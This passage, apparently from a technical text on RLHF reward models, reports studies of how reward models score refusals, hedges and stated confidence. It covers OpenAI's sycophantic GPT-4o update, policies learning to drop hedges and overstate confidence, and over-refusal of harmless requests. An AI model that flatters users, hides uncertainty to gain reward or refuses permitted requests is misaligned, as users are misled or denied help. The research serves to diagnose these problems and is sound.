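Zheng and colleagues then gave the same five kinds of reply to five reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, and to GPT-4o acting as a judge. They used 45 questions, including the 20 from the user study, plus 440 from CASE-Bench, a set of requests that look harmful but become harmless in the right context. They presented each question in three versions, with no stated motive, a benign one or a malicious one.

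Of the types of refusal, users liked partial compliance most, but reward models often scored it lowest. Several reward models scored direct refusal highest when the motive was malicious, although users liked it least. Motive had a large effect on most of the scores. Adding a malicious motive to harmless-looking questions changed the preferred replies from full and partial compliance to direct and explained refusals.

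The reward models also differed in how they ranked full compliance. On CASE-Bench, QRM-Gemma and Tulu ranked it first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Two developers who trained the same policy on the same prompts could therefore get different refusal behavior if they used different reward models.

Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance. They suggest that reward models partly explain this, which fits the scores, but they did not train any policy to test it. A gap between users' preferences and reward models' scores also does not show which is wrong. A vague answer might score low because labellers wanted refusals to be open, or because the reward model learned that vague text usually loses comparisons.

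### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o update

Companies also collect judgements from people using their products. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller account, describes the rollout, which began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, and the process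 took about 24 hours.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it also said that such feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

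A thumbs-up records even less than a comparison does, because the user sees no alternative. Users can also give one before they discover that the response is wrong. A tenant may like an invented summary of a lease and give it a thumbs-up, then learn the real rent a month later.

The tests before release had the same weakness. Users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch.

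OpenAI is a good source for what it changed, what its testers reported and why it released the update, especially where the facts are embarrassing. Its explanation of the cause is much less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The changes also involved memory and fresher data, and the posts give no measurements that separate their effects. The company has an interest in how people understand the episode, and outsiders cannot repeat the training. To find out how much the thumbs data contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without that signal, keep everything else the same, and compare how sycophantic the two versions were.

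## What tests of finished reward models find

A finished reward model is easy for outsiders to study, unlike the GPT-4o update, because anyone who has its weights can score a completion, change a few words and score it again. Researchers have used this method to find out how reward models score expressions of doubt, and benchmarks use labelled completions to test how they score refusals and factual errors.

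### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose two replies give the same title and year for the obscure researcher's first paper, but the second begins "I'm not sure, but I think". That is the only difference, so any gap between their scores comes from those words. In ordinary preference data, two completions usually differ in length, accuracy and much else. If the hedged one loses, the labeller may have disliked the hedge or the answer that came with it.

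The test shows that a reward model penalises a hedge, but not why. Labellers may have disliked hedges. Hedged completions may also have contained worse answers on average, so that the reward model learned to treat hedging as a sign of a bad answer. Or the penalty may come from the language model the developers started from. Telling these explanations apart would require training several reward models on altered data or from different starting models.

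Unlike an abstention, a hedged completion gives an answer. If a user asks when a paper came out and the paper does not exist, "I'm not sure, but I think it appeared in 2009" is still made up.

### Hedges and words of certainty

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The prompts asked for the capital of a country, and the completions were only openings, such as "I think it's", that named no city. The test used 30 common phrasings and 183 question-response pairs.

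| Kind of opening | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| With words of certainty ("I'm certain it's") | 0.82 |
| Hedged | −1.86 |

The reward model scored a plain statement 5.89 higher than a hedged one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means odds of about 360 to 1 in favour of the plain statement. Words of certainty also lowered the score, so this reward model did not simply favour confidence.

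Zhou and colleagues then examined four preference datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train the model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with words of certainty. Words of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts. The researchers concluded that labellers were biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

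The bias in the labels is far smaller than the penalty in the scores. If labellers had chosen plain texts over hedged ones in 55% of pairs, the fitted gap in reward would be about 0.2. The test completions also stopped before giving an answer, and the training data probably contained few replies like that. The scores are good evidence that this reward model penalizes hedging, but weak evidence of how large the penalty is in complete replies.

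A penalty on hedging matters because readers treat plain statements as confident ones. In a separate experiment by the same team, participants chose to rely on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. When an answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. If a false citation scores higher without its hedge, the policy learns to omit the words that would have made readers check it.

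### Confidence on a scale of 0 to 10

Reward models may also teach policies to overstate their confidence when they give it as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of completions from RewardBench and added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10. They attached a random low score (0 to 3) or high score (7 to 10) to each completion.

When two versions of a completion differed only in the confidence level they stated, the reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher. This happened with both the better and the worse completion of a pair. One of the models was ArmoRM, which had the best overall score in the published RewardBench results. The language models tested stated a wide range of confidence levels before RLHF, but mostly levels near the top afterwards.

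Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. The first trains the reward model further on copies of each pair with high and low confidence attached:

loss = −log σ(r(winner, high) − r(winner, low)) − log σ(r(loser, low) − r(loser, high))

The loss raises the score for high confidence in the winning completion and for low confidence in the losing one.

The second correction leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts the reward while the policy trains. A program removes the stated confidence, gets a score r for the rest of the completion and compares it with m, a running average of recent scores. If s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the policy receives:

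reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5) = m + 2s(r − m)

At full confidence, the reward is twice as far from the average as the original score was, and at zero confidence it equals the average. A policy whose expected score is below average therefore does best by stating zero confidence. Because the reward is linear in the stated confidence s, a policy whose expected score is even slightly above average does best by stating full confidence rather than, say, 6 out of 10.

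The researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the difference between each group's confidence and its accuracy, a measure called expected calibration error. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and it is right 70% of the time, the error is 20 points. The table gives the error for Llama3-8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning.

| Question set | Imitation training only | Standard RLHF | With corrected reward model | With adjusted reward |
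|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |

Both corrections reduced the error on all six sets, and accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of standard RLHF. The evidence that RLHF caused the problem is more mixed. Leng and colleagues report that standard RLHF made calibration worse, but in these rows it reduced the error on four of the six sets, partly because the model answered more questions correctly.

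The corrections helped least on the hardest questions. Without written reasoning, the model got about one GSM8K problem in ten right, and its calibration error stayed above 80 points even after correction. It still assigned high confidence to answers that were usually wrong, when abstaining would have been most useful.

Neither correction needs an answer key, which saves work, but both reproduce the labellers' mistakes. If a labeller preferred a false citation to an abstention, the first correction teaches the reward model to favour high confidence in that citation.

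### Five reward models in 2026

Newer reward models still penalise hedges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose models share a training procedure but use different base models. Another was from the Allen Institute for AI, and the last was the older OpenAssistant model from Zhou and colleagues' study.

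The researchers used more than 27,000 test questions from four sets. GSM8K-MC contains school mathematics problems, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, PlausibleQA has wrong answers chosen for their plausibility, and BigBench mixes many kinds of task. Every answer had a plain version ("The answer is…") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…"). A reward model capable of the task should rank the four possible completions in this order:

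1. correct and plain
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and plain

An unnecessary hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but a hedge on a wrong answer at least warns the reader. The table averages the results over the four question sets, weighting each equally.

| Reward model | Correct scored above wrong, both plain | Hedged correct scored above plain wrong | Hedged wrong scored above plain wrong |
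|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 34% |

A model that followed the expected order would get 100% in every column. All five models generally scored a wrong answer higher when it had no hedge. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time.

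Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, picked the correct answer 73% of the time when neither answer was hedged, but less than half the time when only the correct answer was. On GSM8K-MC, all five models usually scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

The older OpenAssistant model had the smallest drop, 9.4 points, but its accuracy on these questions was already near chance, so it had little to lose. Its result does not contradict the large penalty that Zhou and colleagues found.

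The newer models also penalised hedging almost regardless of whether they could identify the correct answer. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork-Llama-8B always ranked the plain correct answer above its hedged version, whether or not it ranked the correct answer above the wrong one. A useful reward model would penalise hedging less when the answer is doubtful.

Fein and colleagues also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the level the reward model scored highest matched the answer's correctness. The best model's correlation was 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the OpenAssistant model's was close to zero.

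### Removing the hedge penalty

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the penalty without retraining the reward models. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, its internal activation. The researchers averaged these lists over a set of hedged answers, did the same for the plain versions, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, that distinguishes hedged texts from plain ones. For each new text with activation h, they removed the part that lies along this direction:

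h′ = h − (p·h)p

Here p has length one, and p·h measures how far the activation points in the hedged direction. If the last layer computes the score as a weighted sum w·h, the new score is:

new score = old score − (w·p)(p·h)

In effect, the repair estimates how hedged a text is and cancels the points that the reward model took off for it.

After the repair, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of less than 2 points in all four newer models. Hedged correct answers beat plain wrong ones in 60% to 75% of comparisons, compared with 28% to 53% before. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed. The repaired models' preference for plain answers also depended more on their own ability. On PlausibleQA questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, it still preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one 74% of the time. On those it ranked wrongly, the repair reduced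 this figure from 87% to 23%.

But removing the penalty on hedging does not make a model prefer hedged wrong answers to plain ones. After the repair, the four newer models scored the hedged answer higher in only 60% to 70% of comparisons, averaged over the question sets, while the expected order requires 100%. The repair can also remove useful information. When the researchers fully removed the directions for stated confidence, Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39, but Skywork-Llama-8B's fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of each direction avoided this drop.

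The same method failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could otherwise answer. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models agree less with users who were right, or caused other problems.

Corrections made during training can also overshoot. Older reward models often favoured long completions, so developers selected training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues found that AllenAI-Llama-8B had the opposite bias. It scored a correct mathematics solution above a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% when a language model had rewritten it to be longer. Similarly, training reward models to stop penalising hedges could lead them to favour unnecessary hedging.

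These experiments used questions with known answers and one standard hedge. To check the repair on other material, the researchers looked at 257 RewardBench 2 cases where it changed the preferred completion. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred completions as more uncertain than the ones they replaced, at 3.29 out of 10 against 2.40. The researchers did not train a policy with the repaired scores, so the study does not show whether a policy would learn to hedge more accurately.

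### How benchmarks test refusals

Benchmarks measure broader abilities than these experiments, but the two completions in a benchmark pair usually differ in several ways at once. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse completion. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better completion higher.

The safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them, the better completion refuses a request that a model should refuse. In the other 250, the request only sounds harmful, like a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and the better completion answers it. Reporting the two groups separately shows whether a reward model favors answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones.

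| Reward model | Dangerous requests: refusal scored higher | Harmless requests that sound harmful: answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 93% | 87% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93% | 42% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18% | 95% |

A single safety score would hide much of this. A reward model that always favoured refusal would score 66%, because refusal is the preferred response in two-thirds of the pairs.

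*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one right completion and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them, compared with 50% on the original. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The table shows some of the published results, including some for language models that act as judges.

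| Model | Factuality | Safety | Ties | Average of all six subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 84.6 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (judge) | 87.2 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 75.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 82.7 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

Fein and colleagues report a higher overall score for Skywork-Llama-8B, 89.4, but the difference may come from the averaging. Malik and colleagues weight each subset equally, and their figures average 89.2 if every prompt counts equally and Ties is left out.

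The Safety subset has 450 prompts, each with one completion that declines and three that comply. If declining is right every time, as this design suggests, a reward model that always preferred the refusal would score 100%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise unnecessary refusals. High scores may also be fragile, since *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests reward models on altered inputs, found weaknesses in nearly all of them on this subset.

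### Factual errors and abstentions

For the Factuality subset, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary completions and completions from models told to include subtle errors. Two language models then judged each completion separately, and the researchers kept its label only if both judges agreed. This removes many doubtful cases, but a fabrication that both judges miss can still be labeled correct.

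An abstention such as "I don't know which paper came first" does not fit this scheme well, because it makes no claim about the paper for the judges to mark as accurate or inaccurate. The subset measures whether a reward model can distinguish a true answer from a false one, but not whether it would score an abstention above the false one when no true answer is available.

None of these studies or benchmarks reports how often a reward model scores an abstention above a fabricated answer. Reward models penalize hedges, which suggests they may penalize abstentions too, but they could treat the two differently. An abstention might score even lower than a hedge because it gives no answer, or higher because it resembles the refusals preferred for harmful requests. A direct test would score a correct answer, an abstention and a fabrication for each of several questions like the one about the obscure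 researcher, and would report the gaps between the scores as well as their order.

### Accuracy and the size of the gap

Accuracy counts a pair as correct whether the reward model scores the preferred completion 0.01 points higher or 10 points higher. Two reward models could therefore both be 100% accurate in ranking correct citations above abstentions and abstentions above false citations. They could still differ widely in how likely a citation must be to be correct before guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

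Rare errors can also outweigh many correct choices. Suppose a reward model scores the abstention half a point higher in 95 of 100 pairs, and the fabrication 20 points higher in the other five. Its accuracy is 95%, but the fabrications score about 0.5 points more than the abstentions on average. A policy that learns to write the kind of fabrication found in those five pairs could gain far more than this average.

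Fein and colleagues' repair shows that a reward model's accuracy can barely change even when the gaps between its scores shrink considerably. Removing the hedge direction from one of the Skywork models reduced the average score gap between right and wrong completions on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2, but accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of the three Skywork models. Unless developers rescaled the scores, a policy trained on the repaired model would receive much smaller differences in reward, while the penalty for drifting from its starting point stayed the same.

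The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 partly tests the size of score differences. Its 102 questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", each have several equally good answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread within the correct group. If "red" scores 5, "green" scores 2 and "brown" scores 1, the order is right, but the two correct answers are 3 points apart while "green" is only 1 point above a wrong answer. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "green".

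This comparison is still relative. It can show that one gap is too small compared with another, but not that the penalty for a false citation should be nine times the reward for a correct one. Researchers can also leave the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) did so because the subset did not fit its evaluation method. Most results on these benchmarks therefore mainly measure whether a reward model puts responses in the right order, including results for the ordinal losses that some researchers use to train on graded preferences.

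Benchmark accuracy also does not consistently predict how well a reward model works in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores are a much better predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of 16 completions, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. That task depends mostly on whether the model ranks the completions in the right order.

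Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the scores, and the benchmark was less informative about its results. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, and the ones that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies when they came from a different starting model than the policy, so a developer cannot choose a reward model by benchmark score alone.

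## Experiments that record more than a winner

A labeller who prefers an abstention to a false citation can also say how much better the abstention is. Several datasets record this judgement, usually in three or four grades from "slightly better" upwards. Researchers have compared reward models trained on the same completions with and without the grades, or with different losses for using them.

### Three ways to use preference strength

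Suppose the reward model scores the abstention 1 point above the false citation, so the reward gap d is 1, and the labeller gives the abstention the top grade. The plain loss does not depend on the grade and is −log σ(1) = 0.31.

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) subtracted a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(d − m)

Meta's labellers chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better", and Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively. With a margin of 3, the loss for the example is −log σ(1 − 3) = −log σ(−2) = 2.13. The reward model ranks the pair correctly by 1 point, but the loss is the same as the plain loss would be if the false citation were 2 points ahead. Lambert reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the team scaled up.

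A second method multiplies the loss by the strength. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced it with weights of 3, 2 and 1:

loss = −m × log σ(d)

This has the same effect as counting the pair three times, and the example's loss becomes 0.94.

The third method turns the grade into a probability p that the preferred completion really is better:

loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d)

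*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values for four grades. The example's loss is then 0.36. A soft label p also sets a target for the gap, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for the top grade and 1.10 for a slight preference. If the gap exceeds the target, training narrows it.

The next table shows how hard each loss pushes the two scores apart when the gap is 1.

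| Loss | Push after "slightly better" | Push after the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Margin | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Weighted | 0.269 | 0.807 |
| Soft label | 0.019 | 0.219 |

With any of the three, a strong preference widens the gap more than a slight one, so the strength of preferences affects when a policy should guess. Suppose, as before, that labellers prefer a correct citation to an abstention 95% of the time and an abstention to a false citation 80% of the time. Suppose also that all their preferences are slight, except in the last column of this table, where the labellers who reject the false citation give the abstention the top grade.

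| Loss | Guessing pays above, if all preferences are slight | Guessing pays above, if the false citation loses by the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32% | 32% |
| Margin | 36% | 51% |
| Weighted | 32% | 46% |
| Soft label | 39% | 60% |

The lawyer and the novelist, whose identical rankings once gave identical labels, could now give different labels, and the lawyer's policy would guess less often. How much less often depends on numbers the developers picked. Raising the top weight from 3 to 10 would move the break-even under the weighted loss to 56%. A break-even of 90% would need a weight of about 80 billion, because the weight affects the gap only through its logarithm. Afsharrad and colleagues object that nobody has a principled way to choose these numbers, and that developers must choose them again whenever a dataset uses different grades.

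The scale also has a top grade, so a labeller who has already used it against a completion with a wrong publication year cannot grade one with an invented dose of medicine more harshly.

### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

Comparing these losses fairly requires the same completions and labels for each. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, built a dataset for this purpose. Annotators saw a prompt and two completions, and rated each completion on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. They then chose the better completion and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Three to five people judged most pairs.

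Wang and colleagues did not let annotators rate two completions as equally good, because they wanted annotators to look for small differences. Annotators could label both completions invalid when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, as might happen if each contained a false citation. This is one of the few labels in any of these datasets that measures absolute quality, but the researchers excluded it from the training data.

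For each pair they averaged the three most similar judgements. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three judgements were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 in the raw data to 0.88. Much of that rise comes from removing the judgements that disagreed.

Ratings and preferences matched far better here than in Bansal and colleagues' study, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness ratings. The same people gave both judgements in one sitting, and averaging removed some of the noise. The comparisons still added detail, since the averaged preference favoured one completion in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

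Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained some on the preferences and others to predict the helpfulness rating itself by minimizing squared error. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, overall and on its safety section, where the better completion is often a refusal.

| Training | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences, plain loss | 91.5 | 90.5 |
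| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 | 94.6 |
| Preferences, weighted loss | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with weighted loss | 93.7 | 94.3 |

These differences are small, and some may be luck. For each method, the researchers tested several versions saved during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. The margin loss gained 4 points on safety but lost 3 on reasoning, so its overall score didn't change. The safety gains are also hard to interpret because the dataset excludes unsafe prompts and completions. Its annotators can't have compared many refusals of harmful requests, so the reward models probably learned something more general that also raised their safety scores.

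Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin loss did worse than the weighted loss because it penalises pairs that are already in the right order. In the abstention example, the margin loss was 2.13 and the weighted loss was 0.94. If the false citation were 3 points ahead instead, the margin loss would be 6.00 and the weighted loss 9.15. The weighted loss therefore concentrates training on serious mistakes.

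The ratings supply a fixed scale, which graded preferences cannot. A reward model trained on the ratings gives scores between about 0 and 4, where 0 means unhelpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. If four completions all recommend a dangerous dose, it can score all four near 0. The best preference-trained model gave RewardBench completions scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and a completion that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse.

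Preferences still added information that the ratings lacked. When Wang and colleagues started from the ratings model and continued training on the ratings converted into pairs, accuracy stayed at about 93. Continuing instead on the annotators' direct comparisons raised accuracy to 93.7.

### Learning where the grades begin

Afsharrad and colleagues replaced hand-picked margins and weights with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It assumes that a labeller's grade depends on the reward gap, and that thresholds divide the range of possible gaps into one interval per grade. The probability of a grade is:

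P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

The lowest grade has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade the labeller gave.

Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.0, and the abstention again scores 1 point higher than the false citation.

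| Label | Range of the reward gap | Probability when the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention much better | above 3.0 | 11.9% |
| Abstention better | 1.5 to 3.0 | 25.8% |
| Abstention slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| False citation slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% |
| False citation better | −3.0 to −1.5 | 5.8% |
| False citation much better | below −3.0 | 1.8% |

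If the labeller chooses "much better", the loss is −ln 0.119 = 2.13, the same as the margin loss with a margin of 3. For the top grade, ordinal regression is therefore a margin loss with a learned margin. An intermediate grade such as "slightly better" is most probable in the middle of its interval, at a gap of 1.0, so training on that label narrows a larger gap. Under the plain loss, a label can only raise the winner's score relative to the loser's.

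Learned thresholds, unlike fixed ones, can grow without limit during training, along with the scores. Suppose every gap in the training data already lies in the right interval. Multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 keeps every gap in its interval but raises the labels' probabilities. For a gap of 1.0 between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, the label's probability is 24%. It rises to 46% if everything doubles and 99% if everything grows tenfold. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that no finite scores and thresholds then minimize the loss, since larger ones always fit better. When they trained without any restraint, the thresholds and scores kept growing.

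They address this with regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. The thresholds and the scores then settle, but the overall size of the scores depends partly on how heavy a penalty the developer chose.

### How much ordinal regression helped

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two Nvidia datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Their most successful version was symmetric, meaning that the thresholds for "A is much better" and "B is much better" were equally far from zero. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy.

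| Data and starting model | Margin | Weighted | Soft label | Symmetric ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.749 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.764 |

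Ordinal regression came first in three of the six rows. The weighted loss beat it in both Mistral runs, and the soft label beat it when Zephyr was trained on HelpSteer2. The ranking of the three older losses also changed from row to row, so a developer could not have predicted from one row which loss to use in another. Each figure comes from a single random seed.

A test with damaged labels gives some idea of how much these scores can vary. The researchers moved a share of the HelpSteer2 grades up or down by one level at random and retrained the Llama model. Its average ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, with the highest score coming from the run where they moved every grade. That spread is nearly as wide as the lead over the margin loss in the first row. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that the method tolerates labelling errors. It also suggests that exact grades matter little for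 accuracy on RewardBench.

Predicting the grade itself is a more direct test of whether a reward model has learned preference strength. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. The paper's main text also gives higher figures, about 55% and 85%, which the appendix shows are from HelpSteer3 validation data.

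According to Wang and colleagues, 22% of the HelpSteer2 pairs averaged out as equal and another 33% as a slight preference for one response. If the held-out pairs follow the same pattern, always answering "about equal" on this test would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The symmetric model beat both figures, so it had learned something about preference strength, though far from all of it.

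For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues took reward models trained with the three older losses, froze them and fitted thresholds afterwards. The best of these came within one level 48.7% of the time, worse than always answering "about equal". They conclude that the thresholds must be learned together with the scores. But they fitted these thresholds to score gaps on the training pairs, which the reward models had already seen repeatedly. Gaps on new pairs are usually smaller and less reliable, so the thresholds would be misplaced for them. Fitting the thresholds to held-out pairs would be a fairer test.

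### Whether the errors became smaller

The published accuracy tables leave out the plain loss, so readers cannot tell from them what the grades added to ordinary training. A separate analysis of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer2 includes that comparison. On RewardBench, the model trained with the plain loss put 433 pairs in the wrong order, while the symmetric model got 282 wrong.

The count of 282 errors does not fit the main results. Even under the most favourable assumptions, a model with the category scores behind the 0.843 average would make nearly 400 errors, so the counts probably come from a different version of the model or a different set of test pairs. If both counts come from the same test, the drop of about a third is still substantial.

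Afsharrad and colleagues emphasize the size of the errors more. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse completion 3.83 points higher on average. The symmetric model's average margin was 0.50, which is 87% smaller. They conclude that the symmetric model makes mistakes only by small margins, on pairs that are genuinely close.

The average errors are probably not directly comparable, because the penalty on the thresholds keeps the symmetric model's scores small and nothing similar limits the plain model's. Multiplying every score from the plain model by 0.13 would reduce its average error from 3.83 to 0.50 without correcting any of its 433 mistakes. Much of the drop in average error seems to come from this difference in scale, since the largest errors were roughly five times the average for both models, at about 20 points for the plain model and 2.5 for the symmetric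 one.

A fair comparison would divide each error by the typical gap between completions that the same model ranks correctly. The analysis does not report those gaps for the plain model. Scale matters when a policy trains on the scores, but a developer can rescale any reward model by multiplying its scores by a constant.

### Labels for ties

Ordinal regression gives "about equal" an interval of its own. With no other grades, this reduces to the Rao-Kupper model, an older extension of Bradley-Terry. It has one threshold t on each side of zero:

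P(A preferred) = σ(d − t)  
P(B preferred) = σ(−d − t)  
P(tie) = the remainder

If two completions have the same score and t is 0.5, each wins 38% of the time and they tie 24% of the time.

A tie now affects training. The two false citations dated 2009 and 2011 are tied, but suppose the reward model scores one of them 2 points higher because its journal name sounds convincing. OpenAI would have dropped the pair. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the tie has a probability of only 11%, and training pushes each score towards the other with a strength of 0.74. Christiano and colleagues' method, which counts a tie as half a vote for each side, also pushes the scores together, but with a strength of 0.38.

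The Davidson model makes a different assumption. It writes each completion's strength as the exponential of its score and makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths:

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Here a and b are the strengths, and ν controls how common ties are. The chance that A wins is a divided by the same total.

The effect of dropping ties depends on which of these models fits the data. In the Davidson model, the odds between A and B among the decided comparisons are still a to b, so dropping ties leaves less data but still gives the right gap on average. In the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. With a true gap of 1 and t at 0.5, for example, A wins 62% of comparisons and B wins 18%, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to those wins gives a gap of 1.23.

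Neither model distinguishes a tie between two good answers from a tie between two fabrications. Training brings the scores of the two false citations together, but the tie does not determine whether they end up above or below the abstention's score.

### Strength from response times

Asking people to grade the strength of their preferences takes extra effort, and they may be poor judges of it. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use this to infer the strength of a preference from how long the labeller took to choose.

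Raw response times are a poor guide to preference strength, because some people read slowly and some prompts are long. The method therefore compares times only within a group, such as one labeller's comparisons. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, treating faster choices as stronger preferences. It then trains the reward model on this ranking with the Plackett-Luce formula, using each comparison as an item whose score is the reward gap between the preferred completion and its rival. An artificial item with a gap of zero is always ranked last, which trains the model to score every preferred completion above its rival.

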